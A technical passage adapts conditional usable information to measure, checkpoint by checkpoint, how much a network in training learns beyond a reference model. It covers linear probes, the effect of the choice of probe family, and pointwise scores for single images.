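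Hewitt and colleagues compare the layers of finished networks, but their method carries over to a network in training. The definition of $\mu$ becomes

$$\mu_{\mathcal V}(F;L) = I_{\mathcal V}(F\to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(F\to Y|L) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|F) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|L) + H_{\mathcal V}(Y|F,L).$$

Swapping $F$ and $L$ still leaves the value unchanged, although swapping either with $Y$ no longer does. To compute it at a checkpoint:

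1. Take images that neither the network nor the reference has trained on, and split them into two halves.
2. Record the log-probabilities that the network and the reference give to each class.
3. On one half, fit three linear probes that predict the label, using the network's log-probabilities, the reference's, and both together.
4. On the other half, measure the average loss of each probe in bits and put the results into the formula.

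For ten classes, the probe with both inputs has 210 weights, compared with 1,000 cells in the table of counts. It also uses the confidence of each prediction, so a shift in the network's threshold isn't mistaken for non-linear learning. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the probe would still need about five billion weights, so a smaller family of probes would be necessary, such as one with a single weight per model and a constant per word.

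The result depends on the choice of family. On the four networks above, a linear probe given only the yes/no answers recovers the ordinary values exactly. But in the "exclusive or" example with two coin flips, where the ordinary $\mu$ is −1 bit, a linear probe on the two answers learns nothing, so the usable version is zero. A richer family would find the pattern. *Data Checklist*, a 2024 paper that uses conditional usable information to factor out chosen attributes of a dataset, notes that most neural models count as a valid family if one fine-tunes all their weights, so the probe need not be linear.

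However, the fine-tuned networks that *Data Checklist* considers are large, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues warn that a complex model family can overfit. The gain from a richer probe has to be weighed against the number of images available to train it.

The same probes can score single examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper, describes a pointwise form of usable information, which is negative when a model would have done better on that example by ignoring the input. For one image, the unexplained part is the log probability that the joint probe gives the true class, minus the log probability that the reference-only probe gives it. Sorting images by this value would show where the network goes beyond the reference. Averaging it over a group, such as all photographs of cats, does not give the usable information for that group, because the probes learned from all the images.
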